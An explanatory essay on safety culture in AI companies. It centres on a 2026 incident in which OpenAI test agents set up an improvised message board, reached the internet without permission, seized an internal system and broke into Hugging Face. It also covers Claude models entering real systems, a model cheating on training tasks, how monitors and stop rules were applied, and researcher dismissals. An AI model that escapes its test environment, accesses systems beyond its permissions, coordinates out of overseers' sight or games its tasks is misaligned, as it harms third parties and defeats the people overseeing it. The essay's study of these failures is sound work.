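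The code gives examples of signs that a company has such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and people who assess risks have enough independence. In anonymous surveys, staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

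These are indicators rather than separate duties, so a company could lack one and still claim to comply. But the survey is useful because it can show whether people are too afraid to use the channel that California's law requires.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how well people at OpenAI noticed and passed on warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report released with it in August.

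| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board. | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. |
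| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. | OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI's investigators to evidence that its agents were responsible. | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. |

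The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened, but it told Hugging Face on the same day its investigators connected the agents to the break-in. However, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating the same stolen credentials, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long.

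By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know it existed or understand why it mattered. Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, where people recorded the signs of a leak but nobody put them together. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone hid a warning out of fear.

Fear can't be ruled out either. OpenAI has not said whether the team in May filed a report or who received it, whether anyone argued for stopping the test in June, or whether it later disciplined or thanked anyone. These details are also missing from the outside investigation. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. They studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work from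 that week. Staff had missed the first warnings in May and June, so the only detailed public account of what they knew comes from OpenAI.

The June decision may not have been as bad as it looks in hindsight. A security test is meant to produce suspicious activity, and many similar alerts may have turned out harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

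### A rule for stopping

OpenAI's monitoring system now pages security staff and researchers at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. A new procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

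In June, the test continued because nobody had established that it had to stop, whereas under the new rule it would stop unless someone established that it was safe. The rule should also make stopping easier for a junior engineer, who can say that she followed the procedure instead of defending her judgement to a colleague whose work she interrupted. It will also cause some needless pauses.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. They are less likely to detect a problem that looks different. The monitoring also pages the team only for severe alerts, so nobody would be paged if staff or software misjudged a serious warning as mild.

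### Anthropic's search and its missed flags

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents, during tests dating back to April. The models were running in an outside company's test environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find the problem, as a shared report from United's crew might have helped TWA's pilots in 1974.

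According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk parts of its training for several weeks. It added software that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check each test environment before use, monitor tests as they run, and stop any test in which a model goes beyond its instructions. METR was to review the incidents independently.

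Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had spent about a month that spring overhauling the tasks it uses to train models, and found problems with more than 10 per cent of them. But it had largely overlooked the risks of outside tests. It usually reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests were over.

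Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for too long. Like the decision at OpenAI in June, this was a failure to act on a warning already received. Better protection for whistleblowers would probably not have prevented it. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

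### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to that researcher to disappear.

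Their accounts differ from the company's, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports:

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations. | He never shared the company's intellectual property. |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
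| Wang | She accessed an executive's email. | She once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. |

OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once and their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

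That promise resembles a just culture, which would permit punishing a researcher who knowingly gave away a secret design. But if Korbak told METR something he reasonably thought its investigation needed, he made at most an honest mistake. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI has not released its evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons, since the evidence could expose trade secrets or embarrass the researchers, but it could still show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

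California's new law might not help the three researchers even if their account is right. It can protect reports made to the attorney general or to managers, but not those made to METR, a private non-profit. The researchers had also raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand. A court might protect those reports if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but the researchers would have to show that the reports contributed to their dismissal.

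The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever side is right. The three wrote in a letter, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. An employee who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest way to avoid trouble is not to talk to METR at all. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may have been afraid, but they may also have agreed with the decision or followed legal advice. An anonymous survey of the kind the EU code mentions would be better evidence of whether staff are afraid.

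Before their dismissal, all three had criticised AI development in public. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad that he was allowed to say so. Their public criticism may show that OpenAI tolerated dissent, since it did not fire them at once, or it may be the real reason OpenAI fired them.

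Anthropic gives its staff clearer instructions, telling them to share information with the METR researchers it hosts except in certain categories, such as model designs. Anthropic might therefore also have punished someone for leaking a design, but its employees know in advance what they may not share. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end outside oversight. OpenAI has since said it ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share.

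### Investigations from outside

Governments have begun to ask OpenAI for more than it has chosen to publish. In October an Australian inquiry questioned the company about breaches by its agents, including access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which OpenAI had been slow to report to the government. In November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and said the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. In his complaint, he also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI company faced the same problem. No court has yet tested the claims.

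A lawsuit could reveal who knew what in May and June, which voluntary reports have not done. It could also lead other companies to keep fewer written records, much as prosecutions discourage error reports in aviation. That risk would be smaller if companies had to report such incidents and the penalties for concealing an incident were heavier than those for the incident itself.

### Why a safety culture for AI is hard to build

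In 2023 the AI risk researcher David Manheim argued that AI companies need a safety culture because other safeguards depend on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety find what they have missed, but people who don't care treat an audit as a form to fill in and may cheat, as car makers did on emissions tests.

He gave several reasons why such a culture would be hard to build. Developers don't agree on what the main risks are. A miner or a pilot can die in an accident at work, while the worst harms from AI are rare, lie in the future and mostly fall on other people. Safety cultures usually grow out of routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. AI companies also took many habits from universities, where few researchers had to think about dangers from their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Such habits are hard to change once established.

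David Robinson helped write OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. When he resigned, he criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening their safeguards when problems appear, according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had done that summer.

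The incidents of 2026 have weakened part of Manheim's argument. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is a present danger, and engineers can build routines around it, such as the 30-minute rule. The other obstacles he describes remain. No OpenAI engineer was in physical danger from the Hugging Face attack, and people can agree that agents must stay inside their tests and still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

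He also overstates older industries' caution when he says that nuclear operators and airlines stop everything for a safety problem. Operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant restarted the reactor with acid on its lid. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Mark Peters suggested adapting nuclear safety methods to AI. Borrowing the rules and the investigators makes sense, but even at nuclear plants, routines can fail when people stop asking what a warning means.

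### AI teams and hazardous industries

Four conditions make it easier for people in hazardous industries to raise a concern and for someone to act on it. AI companies only partly meet them.

| Condition | Hazardous industries | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Air traffic services learn from hundreds of small incidents a year. | Alerts and small failures are common, but say little about rare catastrophes. |
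| A known safe action | A chemical plant can close the valve. | Staff can pause a test or return to an earlier version of a model, but may not know when it is safe to resume. |
| An independent investigator | America's National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash. | METR and Redwood investigate by invitation and depend on the company for access. |
| Protection for those who report | NASA and Danish law protect many people who report honest errors. | California protects some staff when they report certain dangers to certain people. |

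Feedback has improved most, though it can mislead. In Perrigo's article, Edouard Harris, another co-author of the State Department report, compares the attitude of some AI developers to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one pull of the trigger and decides to pull it again. With one bullet in six chambers and a new spin before each pull, a player has a 58 per cent chance, (5/6)³, of surviving three pulls. Three successful launches would likewise be weak evidence that the fourth is safe.

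AI teams can take some safe actions more easily than a chemical plant can. In February, Anthropic saw a model learning to cheat on its tasks, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. A chemical plant cannot undo a worker's burns in the same way. But it is hard to judge when to restart. OpenAI repaired the system that the agents had taken over and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. A pause also delays work, which a company racing its rivals may be unwilling to accept.

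An independent investigator would need to be free to choose which weeks to examine, interview staff in private and publish the results without the company's permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this than the review of Hugging Face did, but Anthropic still decides whether to admit the evaluators and could choose not to renew the agreement.

Protection for staff affects how much such an investigator can learn. Edmondson, who also spoke at the workshop, listed rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people keep quiet. The dismissals at OpenAI add the fear of being fired for talking to an evaluator. Even evaluators who work inside a company will miss a good deal if engineers are afraid to talk to them. California could reduce that fear by adding approved outside evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report to.
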